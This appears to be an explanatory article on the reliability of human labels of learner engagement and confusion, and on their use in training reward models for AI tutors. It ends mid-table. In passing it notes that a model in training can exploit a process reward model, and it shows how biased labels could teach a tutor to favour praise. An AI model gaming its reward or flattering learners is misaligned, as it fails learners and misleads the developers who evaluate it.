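# How reliable human labels of learner engagement and confusion are for training reward models

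## What the labels are and what a reward model would do with them

For about two decades, education researchers have labelled learners' states moment by moment. An observer watches a student for a few seconds and writes down a category, such as engaged, confused, bored or frustrated. Sometimes the student reports the state instead. Researchers have used the labels to study which states go with learning, and to train software to recognise them without an observer. The labels could also be used to train AI tutors. Developers train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, and a reward model could score each of a tutor's turns by whether it leaves the learner engaged or confused. How well that would work depends partly on how good the labels are.

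### Engagement, affect and confusion

Engagement is a learner's involvement in a task. Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris (2004), in *School Engagement*, described three kinds. Behavioural engagement is participation, such as staying on task, persisting and asking questions. Emotional engagement is the learner's reactions to the work, the teacher and the school, such as boredom and interest. Cognitive engagement is the willingness to put in the effort that difficult ideas demand. The three overlap, and Fredricks and colleagues criticised researchers for counting effort as both behavioural and cognitive without separating the effort of finishing a worksheet from the effort of understanding it.

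*Engagement Detection and Its Applications in Learning* (Booth, Bosch and D'Mello, 2023) still uses the three-component scheme. It adds that engagement also depends on the task and on the time span considered, which can range from seconds to years. A label for a single tutor turn covers a span at the short end of that range.

An invented exchange shows how the sides can differ. In an algebra problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, x, and the fraction equals 2/5. A learner correctly reaches 5x = 2(3x − 7) but then writes 5x = 6x − 7. The tutor asks what the 2 outside the bracket multiplies. The learner types "both", changes the 7 to 14, gets the correct answer, x = 14, and opens the next problem.

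This learner is highly engaged behaviourally but may be bored. *The Faces of Engagement*, by Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, describes a student who does the assigned work well and is bored by it. The exchange shows very little about cognitive engagement, because "Both" may reflect a new understanding of brackets or a guess prompted by the fact that the tutor asked at all. Suppose a second learner, given the same question, stops typing and stares at the ceiling for twenty seconds while working out why the 7 has to change. Anyone judging by keyboard activity would call the second learner less engaged, even though that learner is more cognitively engaged than the first.

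Affect means the emotional states that a learner goes through while working. *Puzzle-Solving Activity as an Indicator of Epistemic Confusion* defines boredom as weariness or restlessness from lack of interest, frustration as annoyance at being stuck, and engagement, or flow, as a state of interest that comes from involvement in an activity. "Engagement" therefore has a second meaning, as one emotional state among several. Classroom observers use a similar category, engaged concentration, for a learner who appears absorbed in the task.

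D'Mello and Jensen (2022), in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, prefer "affective state" to "emotion", partly because researchers still dispute whether confusion is an emotion. More importantly here, they point out that nobody can measure an affective state directly, because it is a concept. Both observers and software infer it from what the learner does and from the situation.

Learners are confused when they notice that they do not understand something. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, trace this to a mismatch between incoming information and what the learner already knows. They and their colleagues have also caused confusion deliberately. In one series of experiments, two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, disagreed about the merits of a research study and asked the learner who was right. Learners were more confused than in trials without contradictions. In another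 experiment, a computer tutor told learners that their correct answers were wrong, which also raised confusion. A "confused" label can therefore follow either a well-chosen puzzle or a tutor's mistake.

The label "confused" may not refer to a single state. Baker, Cloude and colleagues (2025), in *The Confrustion Constellation*, argue that there are several kinds of confusion and several of frustration, and that some kinds of confusion have more in common with some kinds of frustration than with each other. Their clearest example is duration. Confusion that a learner resolves has been associated with better outcomes than confusion that persists. A "confused" label for a ten-second interval doesn't distinguish a learner who is about to understand from one who is about to give up.

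### Labelling a moment

A momentary label is a category or rating for one learner over one short stretch of time, usually a few seconds to a minute. In classrooms, observers certified in a procedure called BROMP choose from a fixed list of categories. Whitehill and colleagues had university students rate video clips and still images on a four-point scale, where 1 meant not engaged at all (for instance, with the eyes completely closed) and 4 meant that the person deserved praise for their engagement.

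The labellers worked with the sound off and rated how engaged the person *appeared*. The researchers did not want them to guess at the person's mental state, because that left the task too open-ended. Labellers therefore gave a 1 to a blink in a still image or a glance around the room, so the learner working out the bracket while staring at the ceiling also gets a 1.

A rule like this should improve reliability, which is whether repeated labelling gives the same answer, but it may reduce validity, which is whether the labels measure what they are named after. Whitehill and colleagues point to school checklists that treat sitting quietly and never being late as signs of engagement. Two teachers could fill in such a checklist identically and still be measuring obedience rather than engagement. Good reliability therefore doesn't guarantee validity, though poor reliability does limit it, since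 two observers who contradict each other about the same moment can't both be right.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of moments on which two observers agree. It flatters them when one category is common, because two people who call nearly everything "engaged" will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

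A kappa of 1 means two observers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would if both assigned labels at random, each using each label at their usual rate.

Suppose two observers label 100 moments, each calls 82 of them engaged, and they agree on 90. If they assigned labels at random at those same rates, they would both say "engaged" 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the time and both say "not engaged" 0.18 × 0.18 = 3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 0.705. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or 0.66. If each had called half the moments engaged, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

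The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all moments that fall in a category. Pushing the base rate further makes the effect plainer:

| Moments each observer calls engaged | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Moments both call not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 45 |
| 82 of 100 | 90% | 70.5% | 0.66 | 13 |
| 95 of 100 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0 |

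In the bottom row, the observers still agree nine times out of ten, but they never label the same moment "not engaged". The same problem can arise with any rare state, such as confusion.

Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo warn in the *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* that the same kappa value doesn't mean the same thing in every data set, because a value such as 0.8 is harder to reach in some than in others. Kappa alone also doesn't show whether two observers differed at random, looked at slightly different instants, or held consistently different ideas of what boredom looks like. Whitehill and colleagues used a weighted version of kappa for ordered scales, which penalizes mistaking a 1 for a 4 more heavily than mistaking a 3 for a 4.

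Two other common measures are Krippendorff's alpha and AUC. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two raters and missing labels. AUC is used to evaluate detectors, which are models trained on human labels to predict a learner's state. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

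### Reward models, and what algebra has that a learner's state lacks

A reward model scores another model's outputs so that developers can train that model to score higher. Some tasks don't need one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Where no such check exists, developers can train a reward model on human judgments and use it to score new outputs, though the score is still a proxy for what they want.

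An outcome reward model scores only the final result, while a process reward model scores each step. For a tutor, the result might be a test at the end of the lesson, and a step would be a single turn. Scoring turns is attractive because one test mark after forty turns gives almost no information about which of them helped.

The best-known evidence that step scores are worth having comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. The fraction problem above comes from their labelling screen. They compared a reward model trained on the step labels with one trained only on final answers, using each to choose the best of 100 candidate solutions to questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The step-trained model chose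 a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the other. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different solutions, but smaller experiments with identical data also favoured step labels. Lightman and colleagues credit the precision of the feedback, which shows where a solution went wrong.

The labellers could check steps mathematically. For example, 5x = 2(3x − 7) expands to 5x = 6x − 14, so a step that gives 5x = 6x − 7 is wrong. Some steps did require judgment, and labellers could mark a step neutral if it was valid but misleading or unhelpful. Still, the researchers could label some solutions themselves and admit only labellers who matched those labels at least 75% of the time. Ocumpaugh and colleagues consider a gold standard of this kind impossible to obtain for affective states, so a trainee BROMP observer has to match another observer instead.

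Since 2023, researchers training reward models for mathematics have moved far away from human step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large body of work on producing step labels automatically. One early method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that such scores are often noisy and depend heavily on which model writes the continuations. The method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor final answers.

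The sharpest comparison with Lightman and colleagues' 2023 human labels comes from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes each proof step in both ordinary prose and the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The result of Lean's check becomes the label. This method produced 152,000 labelled steps without human annotation, and a verifier trained on them beat one trained on the human labels on four of five benchmarks. The automatic labels are still far from perfect. Another AI model audited 30 steps marked as mathematical errors in each of the two largest error classes, and judged 13 of them to be sound in each class.

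Neither Lean nor Math-Shepherd seems likely to carry over to a learner's state. No program can check whether somebody is bored. Math-Shepherd needs many continuations from the same point, and nobody can return a child to the same moment of a lesson twenty times. A simulated learner could go back, but somebody would have to check the simulation against real learners. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more broadly that, outside mathematics, it is rarely clear whether a single action is correct, and developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. It adds that a process reward model is itself a learned model, which the model in training can learn to exploit.

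Unlike a mathematical step label, which describes the step itself, an engagement label describes the learner, and the tutor's turn is only one cause of the learner's state.

### One tutor turn, from label to training

Suppose a developer wants to train on engagement labels in the earlier example of the tutor's question about the bracket. A camera records the learner, and an observer rates the ten seconds after the question a 4. The developer has to decide which turn to credit for the rating. The obvious choice is the question, the turn just before, though the learner may just like algebra or may still be reacting to something from two turns earlier. If the developer credits the question and counts 3 and 4 as engaged, the question goes into the training data with the label 1.

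The reward model is then trained on thousands of such turns. For a text tutor, it would typically take in the text of the conversation up to and including the turn, without the view of the learner's face that the observer had, and return a number r between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues give the standard penalty as −log r when the label is 1 and −log(1 − r) when it is 0. If the model returns 0.6 for the bracket question, which the observer labelled engaged, the penalty is 0.51. It would have been 0.92 if the observer had labelled the learner not engaged. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, so r moves towards the share of similar turns that observers labelled engaged.

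The next stage needs no learner at all. The tutor model writes several alternative turns for the same point in a conversation, and the reward model scores each one. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, which Yang and colleagues set out, the training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage. Say there are four candidates:

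| Candidate turn | Reward score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Warm praise, then the corrected line | 0.8 | +1.39 |
| The question about the bracket | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| A restatement of the rule | 0.5 | −0.28 |
| "Check your last line" | 0.3 | −1.39 |

The update makes the wording of turns with positive advantages more probable and that of the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage. It also limits how much the tutor model can change in one step and penalises drift from a reference version. Over many conversations, a tutor whose scores follow this pattern will praise and correct more often and ask fewer bare questions.

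Because the method subtracts the average, a labeling error that shifts all four scores equally, such as observers' generosity raising each by 0.1, does not change the advantages. But if observers were generous only to learners who had just received praise, the praising turn's score would rise relative to the other three, and the tutor would learn to praise.

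## How observers turn a moment into a label

Whether observers are more generous to a learner who has just been praised depends partly on what they can see and how they are instructed to use it. *Says Who?* explains that automated measures of affect are not yet reliable enough to serve as the standard for training detectors, so a person has to supply the label. That person may be an observer in the classroom, an expert with a recording, or a stranger paid to label a ten-second clip.

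### BROMP: live coding in the classroom

BROMP grew out of a 2004 study of students who "gamed the system", meaning they got through educational software by exploiting its features instead of learning the material. The first observers coded only behaviour, and codes for affect followed in 2007. Observers now use a phone app that brings up one student at a time, and they pick one code for behaviour and one for affect. In the most widely used version, the behaviour codes are on task, on-task conversation, off task, gaming the system and "?". The affect codes are boredom, confusion, engaged concentration, frustration and "?".

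The app goes through the students in a fixed order, so the observer can't choose whom to look at. According to the University of Pennsylvania page on BROMP, this is meant to avoid a bias towards the more interesting things going on in the room. A student who throws an eraser gets no more codes than one who reads quietly. Without this rule, estimates of how much of the time students are engaged would overcount dramatic moments.

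The observer then has up to 20 seconds, and records only the first behaviour and the first affective state. Ocumpaugh and colleagues allow a few extra seconds to work out what the first state was, but not to wait for one that is easier to identify. If the first state stays unclear and the student then laughs at something across the room, the observer should record "?". This stops observers from recording a later state in place of a brief or subtle one. It also means that if a confused student works out the answer after twelve seconds, the record still shows only confusion.

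Observers code behaviour and affect separately because a student can game the system while bored or while frustrated. The affect code "engaged concentration" refers to whatever the student is mainly doing, so an off-task student absorbed in a doodle gets it too. If a developer collected these codes and ignored the behaviour codes, the reward model would reward doodling as well.

Observers judge a student's affect from the face, posture, speech, work on the screen and interactions with other people, taken together. Any one of these can mislead. Students often scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are frustrated, and a yawn may only mean that a student stayed up late. Ocumpaugh and colleagues report that agreement drops substantially when observers focus on specific cues, but they base this on experience and give no figures.

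For the video dataset *CMOSE* (2023), experienced teachers listed telling behaviours, such as active head movements and looking down, and seven labellers who followed the list agreed closely. I think this is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem to conflict, because labellers who share a list weigh each cue the same way, while observers who each pick their own cue do not. But the list also gives looking down the same meaning whether the learner is reading a phone or doing sums on paper, so some of the agreement may only show that the labellers followed the same list.

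Observers use the "?" code when a student's state isn't in the coding scheme, when the student has left the room or noticed the observer, or when they are unsure which code applies. The BROMP manual includes a log from one training session, with 33 observations over about 18 minutes. The observer coded affect as concentrating 23 times, confused twice, bored twice and "?" six times. Researchers usually leave out the "?" cases when they train detectors. A reward model trained on the remaining cases would have no examples of the moments that the observer found hardest to code, but it would still have to score tutor turns that fall in such moments.

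Coverage in the same log is thin. The first student on the list received three codes, with gaps of about twelve and six minutes. An AI tutor could take many turns in that time, and nearly all of them would go unlabelled.

### What the certification test measures

A trainee reads the manual, discusses ambiguous cases with a certified trainer and shadows the trainer in class, often for two or three periods. The two then code the same students independently. Ocumpaugh and colleagues recommend at least 60 paired observations and require a kappa of at least 0.6 for behaviour and for affect separately. Many trainees finish in a day.

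The trainer gives a hand signal or a countdown so that both people start looking at the same instant. Only the first state counts, so two observers who started three seconds apart could record different codes and both be right. Because the signal removes that source of disagreement, the kappa reflects only judgment and doesn't measure how precisely a label lines up with a short event such as a tutor's turn.

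Sixty observations contain few examples of a rare state. According to the manual, research suggests ten instances of each category, but this is hard to reach. At the rates in the training log, 60 observations would yield about 42 moments of engaged concentration, 4 of confusion, 4 of boredom and 10 of "?". If a trainee labelled all four confused students as engaged and matched the trainer on everything else, they would agree on 46 of the 50 moments not marked "?", or 92%. Chance agreement would be about 78%, giving a kappa of 0.64, so the trainee would pass without having recognised confusion once.

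If either person records "?" for affect, that observation drops out before they calculate kappa for affect, though it can still count for behaviour. If ten of the same 60 moments drop out this way, and the two people agree on 45 of the other 50 with matching totals for each state, kappa is 0.64. If both wrote "?" on the same ten moments, counting "?" as a category would raise kappa to 0.82. If each wrote "?" on five of the ten while the other wrote "engaged concentration", it would lower kappa to 0.33. The official figure is 0.64 in both cases because it doesn't measure whether the two people agree on which moments can be coded.

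Trainees who fail may also try again, after the trainer goes over the disagreements with them and, usually, after more practice. Many need several attempts, and after three the trainer decides whether to continue. Each test has so few observations that chance affects the score. At the base rates above, if the extra practice taught them nothing, a trainee whose long-run kappa was 0.5 would reach 0.6 on a single test a little over a quarter of the time, and on at least one of three tests about 60% of the time. The practice presumably does help, so this overstates the problem, but the score on a passed retest will still tend to be higher than the observer's long-run kappa.

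Certified observers don't have to repeat the test at each new site. Some journal reviewers want them to, but Ocumpaugh and colleagues reply that this is often impractical. They suggest considering a recheck when the set of codes is radically different, and they ask observers to reread the guidelines so that their coding doesn't drift. If a study reports only that its observers held BROMP certification, readers know that each observer once passed the 0.6 agreement threshold, probably while observing other students, but not how well the observers agreed on the study's own data.

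Drawing on earlier work on classroom observation, the manual also argues against constant rechecking because "brainwashing" observers into consistency on ambiguous behaviour pushes them towards one category, when some disagreement would represent the classroom better. Suppose six in ten independent observers would see confusion in a certain kind of moment. A reward model trained on their labels would learn a value of about 0.6. If observers were drilled to call every such moment confused, their kappa would be higher, but the model would learn a value near 1.

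### Experts who work from recordings

Researchers at Intel in Turkey developed HELP because they wanted a learning system that could detect engagement in real time (Aslan, Mete and colleagues, 2017, *Human Expert Labeling Process (HELP)*). *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning* (Khan, Abedi and Colella, 2022) describes several complaints they had about BROMP. A live observer has to decide on the spot and can rarely revise. Moving from student to student breaks up each student's record and misses changes of state. The method also yields few labels for training, and the observer's presence may affect the class. Khan and colleagues objected that the HELP team had not shown that removing the observer produced better labels, and they considered it an open question whether following one student works better than rotating among students.

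Aslan, Okur and colleagues used HELP in *Towards Human Affect Modeling*. They recorded students in an after-school mathematics course with a webcam and screen capture. Five experts with a background in psychology watched the recordings, with sound and the mouse cursor's position, and entered a label whenever they saw a student's state change. The researchers then divided the timeline into windows and took the majority label in each.

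The experts chose among Satisfied, Confused and Bored. Satisfied covered everything from neutral to excited, and Confused could include frustration. BROMP has no neutral category and separates confusion from frustration, so "confused" covers a different set of moments in each procedure.

The same experts also labelled the recordings by whether the student's feeling was positive or negative and by how activated the student seemed. Students looked highly activated in only 3.3% of the moments labelled Confused, although Aslan and colleagues had expected confused students to look that way. Researchers can't assume they can convert one kind of label into the other afterwards.

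Abedi, Safa and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN*, used HELP on a very different group, eleven mostly older heart patients attending online health classes. Three annotators watched video without sound or any other context, and marked the second at which a patient's state changed. Half of the resulting segments lasted nine seconds or less. Annotators chose one of four affective states (Bored, Calm/Satisfied, Confused/Frustrated or Motivated/Excited) and either On-Task or Off-Task. A fixed rule then turned each pair into one label:

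- Off-Task is always Not-Engaged.
- On-Task and Bored is Not-Engaged.
- On-Task with any other affective state is Engaged.

Under this rule, a confused learner who keeps working counts as engaged. A developer who used the combined label could not tell confusion from calm progress.

The researchers also made versions of the dataset with windows of fixed length, in two ways. One gave each window the behaviour that took up most of it. The other called a window Off-Task if the patient was off task at any point in it. The share of windows labelled Engaged came out as follows:

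| Window length | Most common behaviour wins | Any off-task moment counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 57% | 52% |
| 10 seconds | 58% | 47% |
| 30 seconds | 58% | 33% |

Even with the same patients and the same annotators' marks, a processing choice made after labelling is enough to change the result from a group that is mostly engaged to one that is mostly not engaged.

Other judges replay a session without seeing the learner. For *TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four experts in computing education watched programming sessions reconstructed from logs of typing, test runs and questions to an AI tutor. They marked stretches of behaviour such as debugging or seeking help, and met weekly to settle disagreements. In pilot sessions they generally agreed on what the learner was doing, but their start and end times differed by 2.3 seconds on average, which they attributed to the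 strain of watching continuously. An error of that size could move the start of a state from just after a tutor's turn to just before it.

Barron and colleagues labelled behaviour, not affect, but one of their categories is "thinking", which they infer from pauses using automatic rules. A few seconds of inactivity before the next action can count as thinking, while more than 15 seconds without activity counts as idle. Under that rule, the learner who stared at the ceiling for twenty seconds to work out the bracket would be labelled idle.

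Learners can replay their own sessions too. For *DIPSER* (2025), a dataset recorded in classrooms, four experts and the student each marked changes in the student's attention and emotion. The student labelled the previous day's session and had to repeat the work if they had marked fewer than three changes. This rule guards against careless labelling, but it also makes a student whose attention was steady find three changes. The list of nine emotions includes pride, shame and relief but not confusion, so neither the experts nor the student could report it.

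### Crowd votes on ten-second clips

For the *DAiSEE* dataset, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) filmed 112 students through a webcam while they watched one educational and one recreational video. They cut the film into ten-second clips, and ten online workers rated each clip separately for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, from very low to very high. A learner can therefore be rated both highly engaged and highly confused in the same clip, which BROMP's single affect code doesn't allow.

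DAiSEE's scale had no neutral level because workers in early trials had tended to pick neutral when they were unsure, and the researchers wanted them to choose a side. Its doubtful moments therefore stay in the data and look as definite as the rest, whereas BROMP observers mark such moments "?", which removes them from the data.

Two teams of three psychologists labelled 1,157 clips by consensus, and Gupta and colleagues removed every worker whose weighted kappa with the psychologists was below 0.5. That left a median of four ratings per clip. They then discarded clips with fewer than four ratings, which reduced the dataset from 12,583 clips to 9,068.

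To turn the remaining votes into one label, they used a method called Dawid–Skene. It starts with a guess at each clip's correct level, uses the guesses to estimate how often each worker makes each kind of mistake, and uses those estimates to improve the guesses. It repeats this until the estimates settle. In the standard version, the score of a candidate level k for a clip with votes v₁, v₂ and so on is:

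score(k) = p(k) × e₁(k, v₁) × e₂(k, v₂) × …

Here p(k) is the share of clips at level k, and e₁(k, v₁) is the chance that the first worker votes v₁ when the correct level is k. The method is designed to give careful workers more weight than careless ones. The base rate, p(k), also affects the label, and in DAiSEE 94% of clips were labeled as high or very high engagement.

Suppose the only labels were "engaged" and "not engaged", and every worker was right 80% of the time. If three of four workers vote "not engaged", the score for engaged is 0.94 × 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0060, and the score for not engaged is 0.06 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.0061. A three-to-one vote for the rare label is therefore almost a tie, and a two-two split is labeled "engaged". This is the best guess for each clip if the estimates are right, but disengagement needs more visible evidence than engagement to be recorded in the data.

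Gupta and colleagues report two checks of DAiSEE's labels, although Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model* that the dataset appears to have no validation study. Both checks are lenient. In the first, the final labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the clips the psychologists had labelled, but the researchers had already used the psychologists' labels to choose the workers. In the second, ten people saw 100 clips with their labels and said whether they agreed. The majority accepted 84, but accepting an existing label is easier than arriving at it independently.

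### The choices compared

| | BROMP | HELP | DAiSEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of states | Four of affect, four of behaviour, and "?" | Three or four of affect; on or off task | Four, each at four levels |
| Time span | Up to 20 seconds | From one change to the next, then often cut into windows | 10 seconds |
| States recorded | First behaviour and first affect | Every change | A level for all four |
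| Context | The classroom, speech and the screen | Video, usually with sound and the screen | A webcam clip |

Khan and colleagues compared 30 datasets of engagement in virtual learning and found that labels covered anything from a single video frame to 30 minutes. They found no clear instructions for labelling a fixed window in which the learner's state changes. Whitehill and colleagues had this problem with 60-second clips when a student looked disengaged at first and highly engaged at the end. Their labellers found ten-second clips easier. The labellers had also tried adjusting a rating continuously while the video played, but they got used to each student's recent level and began to rate relative to it.

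Very short spans are also a problem because a single frame can misrepresent the clip it comes from. In Whitehill and colleagues' study, one student turned to listen to the experimenter. The student seemed to look away from the task in single frames and got a low rating, but the labeller who watched the whole clip rated the student highly engaged. Thiering and colleagues show the reverse in DAiSEE. One clip is labelled "very low" because the student mostly looks away, but the student looks attentive in one frame. A detector trained on separate frames would learn to associate this attentive face with very low engagement.

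The procedures also differ in whether the rater judges appearance or an inner state. Whitehill and colleagues asked only how engaged a student appeared, while HELP's definitions concern what the student feels (a student is Bored if "feeling bored"). BROMP's definitions mostly describe how a student looks, but observers must also recognise when a student is pretending. One example in the manual is a student who seems confused but understands the material and is flirting with a neighbour. A BROMP observer who realises this shouldn't code confusion, but a rater who judges only appearance from a silent clip probably should.

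### Twenty seconds of algebra under three procedures

In this example, the learner from the fraction problem is in a classroom with a webcam running. The AI tutor has just asked what the 2 outside the bracket multiplies.

- **0–6 seconds:** The learner leans in and scowls at the screen.
- **6–9 seconds:** The learner turns to a neighbour and asks whether the 2 goes with the 7 as well.
- **9–14 seconds:** The neighbour makes a joke about something else, and both laugh.
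- **14–20 seconds:** The learner turns back, types "both" and changes the 7 to 14.

A BROMP observer who reaches this student at the start sees someone on task. The scowl could mean concentration or confusion, so the observer watches for a few more seconds, hears the question to the neighbour and codes confusion. Another observer might reasonably code engaged concentration. The observer records nothing after that. If the observer, following the fixed order, had reached this student nine seconds later, the codes would have been off task for behaviour and "?" for affect, because the usual coding scheme has no code for amusement.

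HELP experts with sound and a screen recording would probably mark two changes, dividing the 20 seconds into three states: on task and confused for nine seconds, off task and cheerful for five, then on task and calm for six. If the 20 seconds are one window, the behaviour is On-Task because the learner was on task for 15 of them, and the combined label is Engaged. If any off-task moment counts, the combined label is Not-Engaged.

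The affect label depends on which states observers can choose from. With the three states that Aslan and colleagues used, the laughter and the calm work both count as Satisfied, which becomes the label because it covers eleven seconds against nine. With the four that Abedi and colleagues used, the laughter is Motivated/Excited and the calm work is Calm/Satisfied. This splits the eleven seconds between two states, so the label becomes Confused/Frustrated, which covers nine.

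DAiSEE's workers would see two clips but not the algebra. The first shows a scowl and then mostly the side of a head, so the votes on engagement might well split, and the method would tend to produce "high". Confusion might also be rated high. The second clip shows some laughter and then typing, which suggests high engagement and very low confusion.

| Procedure | Engagement or behaviour | Affect |
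|---|---|---|
| BROMP, starting at 0 seconds | On task | Confusion |
| BROMP, starting at 9 seconds | Off task | "?" |
| HELP, three states, most common wins | Engaged | Satisfied |
| HELP, four states, most common wins | Engaged | Confused/Frustrated |
| HELP, any off-task moment counts | Not-Engaged | As above, depending on the menu |
| DAiSEE, first clip | High engagement | High confusion |
| DAiSEE, second clip | High engagement | Very low confusion |

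If a developer scored the tutor's question 1 when the label was Engaged and 0 when it was Not-Engaged, the same HELP annotations could produce either score, and only the neighbour's joke would count against the question.

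## How far observers agree with each other

Whitehill and colleagues report kappas from 0.21 to 0.96 for people rating still images of the same students. Agreement figures in other studies of learners vary almost as widely. Much of the spread comes from differences in which moments researchers counted and how fine a distinction they asked observers to make.

### Fixed stops and chosen moments

In *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006) recorded 28 undergraduates who each spent 32 minutes with AutoTutor, a computer tutor that speaks through an animated head and takes typed answers. Four people then judged each session from a video of the learner's face and a recording of the screen: the learner immediately afterwards, a fellow participant (the "peer") a week later, and two research assistants trained in tutorial dialogue and in a system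 for coding facial movements. The assistants worked separately and judged all 28 sessions.

The video stopped every 20 seconds, and at each stop the judge chose among boredom, confusion, flow, frustration, delight, surprise and neutral. Judges could also mark a state between stops if they noticed one. If they saw several states at once, they said which was most pronounced, and the researchers used that one. This gave about 2,500 observations at the fixed stops, and between 78 and 180 at voluntary moments for each pair of judges. The kappas were:

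| Pair | Fixed 20-second stops | Moments judges chose | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and peer | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Learner and trained judge 1 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Learner and trained judge 2 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Peer and trained judge 1 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Peer and trained judge 2 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| The two trained judges | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Labelling at the fixed 20-second stops is the closest match to labelling an AI tutor's turns. According to Graesser and colleagues, a full answer to one question can take 30 to 200 turns, and a typical learner got through three to five questions, so the average interval held about one turn or more. At these stops, the trained judges' kappa was about half the 0.6 that BROMP requires of trainees.

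The trained judges' kappa was much higher at the chosen moments, at 0.71, than at the fixed stops. Base rates don't explain the difference, because chance agreement, calculated from the average share of each state, was roughly 25% at the fixed stops and 23% at the chosen moments. The judges therefore agreed on about 48% of the stops and 78% of the chosen moments.

The two sets of moments were different, though. Neutral, flow and boredom made up 72% of the judgments at the fixed stops but less than 24% at the chosen moments, where confusion, delight and frustration dominated. Graesser and colleagues describe the chosen moments as more animated, which gave the judges more evidence to judge from.

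The way moments were selected probably also raised kappa. Kappa needs two labels, and nobody had to mark anything between stops, so a moment presumably counted for a pair only if both people had marked it. If one judge saw frustration and the other let the video run, the disagreement would be missing from the figure. The sample was also small. The researchers computed kappa separately for each of the 28 learners, and 78 to 180 moments is only about three to six per learner.

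The 0.71 therefore measures whether two trained people give the same name to an emotion they have both noticed, not whether they notice the same emotions. Later researchers have quoted it without this condition, including Gutica and Conati (2013), whose *Student Emotions with an Edu-Game* lists it among the best kappas from earlier studies.

### The ends of the scale and the middle

In their abstract, Whitehill and colleagues report a kappa of 0.96 for telling low from high engagement and 0.56 for telling all four levels apart. The 0.96 covers only still images at the two ends of the scale, levels 1 and 4. It excludes levels 2 and 3, which made up 56% of the images in the main dataset, so it does not measure agreement on whether a student is engaged.

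The researchers also published a table of how individual labellers' choices compared with the average label for the same image:

| Average label, rounded | Labeller chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 25% | 14% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 42% | 49% | 6% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 69% | 19% |
| 4 | 0% | 3% | 55% | 42% |

Labellers in the study by Whitehill and colleagues almost never confused one end of the four-level engagement scale with the other. But images with an average label of 4 were given a 3 more often than a 4, and images with an average label of 2 were given a 3 more often than a 2. When the study tested each level against the other three, kappa was 0.63 for level 1 and between 0.21 and 0.27 for the others. Level 1 includes closed eyes and looking away from the screen, which are easy to see.

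The full-scale figure of 0.56 is higher than most of the others because it is a weighted kappa, in which a one-level disagreement counts a ninth as much as a three-level one.

A developer would more likely need to split the scale in the middle, for example by counting 3 and 4 as engaged and 1 and 2 as not engaged. Combining the table with the share of images at each level gives about 87% agreement for that split and a kappa of about 0.52. When the average label was "not engaged", an individual labeller agreed only about 60% of the time. If a reward model were trained on one person's labels, many disengaged moments in its training data would therefore be marked as engaged.

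Even these figures may overstate agreement. Before training their detectors, Whitehill and colleagues discarded every image whose labels were more than one level apart, which removed 28% of the original 13,584. They write that they used the same selection when they measured human agreement, which would have excluded the worst disagreements. But their table of human labels still contains some two-level gaps that the rule should have removed, so it isn't clear that they applied it throughout.

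*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes the same problem in research on student writing. An earlier study by Ullmann kept only the sentences on which most crowd workers agreed, and then reported kappas of 0.48 to 0.86. The 2026 paper computed alpha on every text, including the hard cases, and got 0.72 for signs of reasoning and 0.68 for signs of perspective.

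### How long a clip should be

Whitehill and colleagues chose their labelling method after comparing three time spans in a pilot. Two labellers watched sessions from start to finish in 60-second clips and reached a kappa of 0.39. Seven labellers rated 505 ten-second clips in random order and reached 0.68. Seven labellers rated still images and reached 0.56. The researchers concluded that about ten seconds is best.

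The number of labellers changed along with the length of the clip, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clip length. Whitehill and colleagues compared each labeller with the average of all the others, which they note usually gives a higher figure than comparing people in pairs. With seven labellers, each person is compared with an average of six others, which is much steadier than the one other person available when there are two.

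A rough correction is possible if every labeller used the scale with the same average and spread, and every pair agreed equally well. A kappa of 0.68 against the average of six others then corresponds to about 0.55 between two individuals, and 0.56 corresponds to about 0.43:

| What labellers rated | Reported kappa | Estimated kappa between two people |
|---|---|---|
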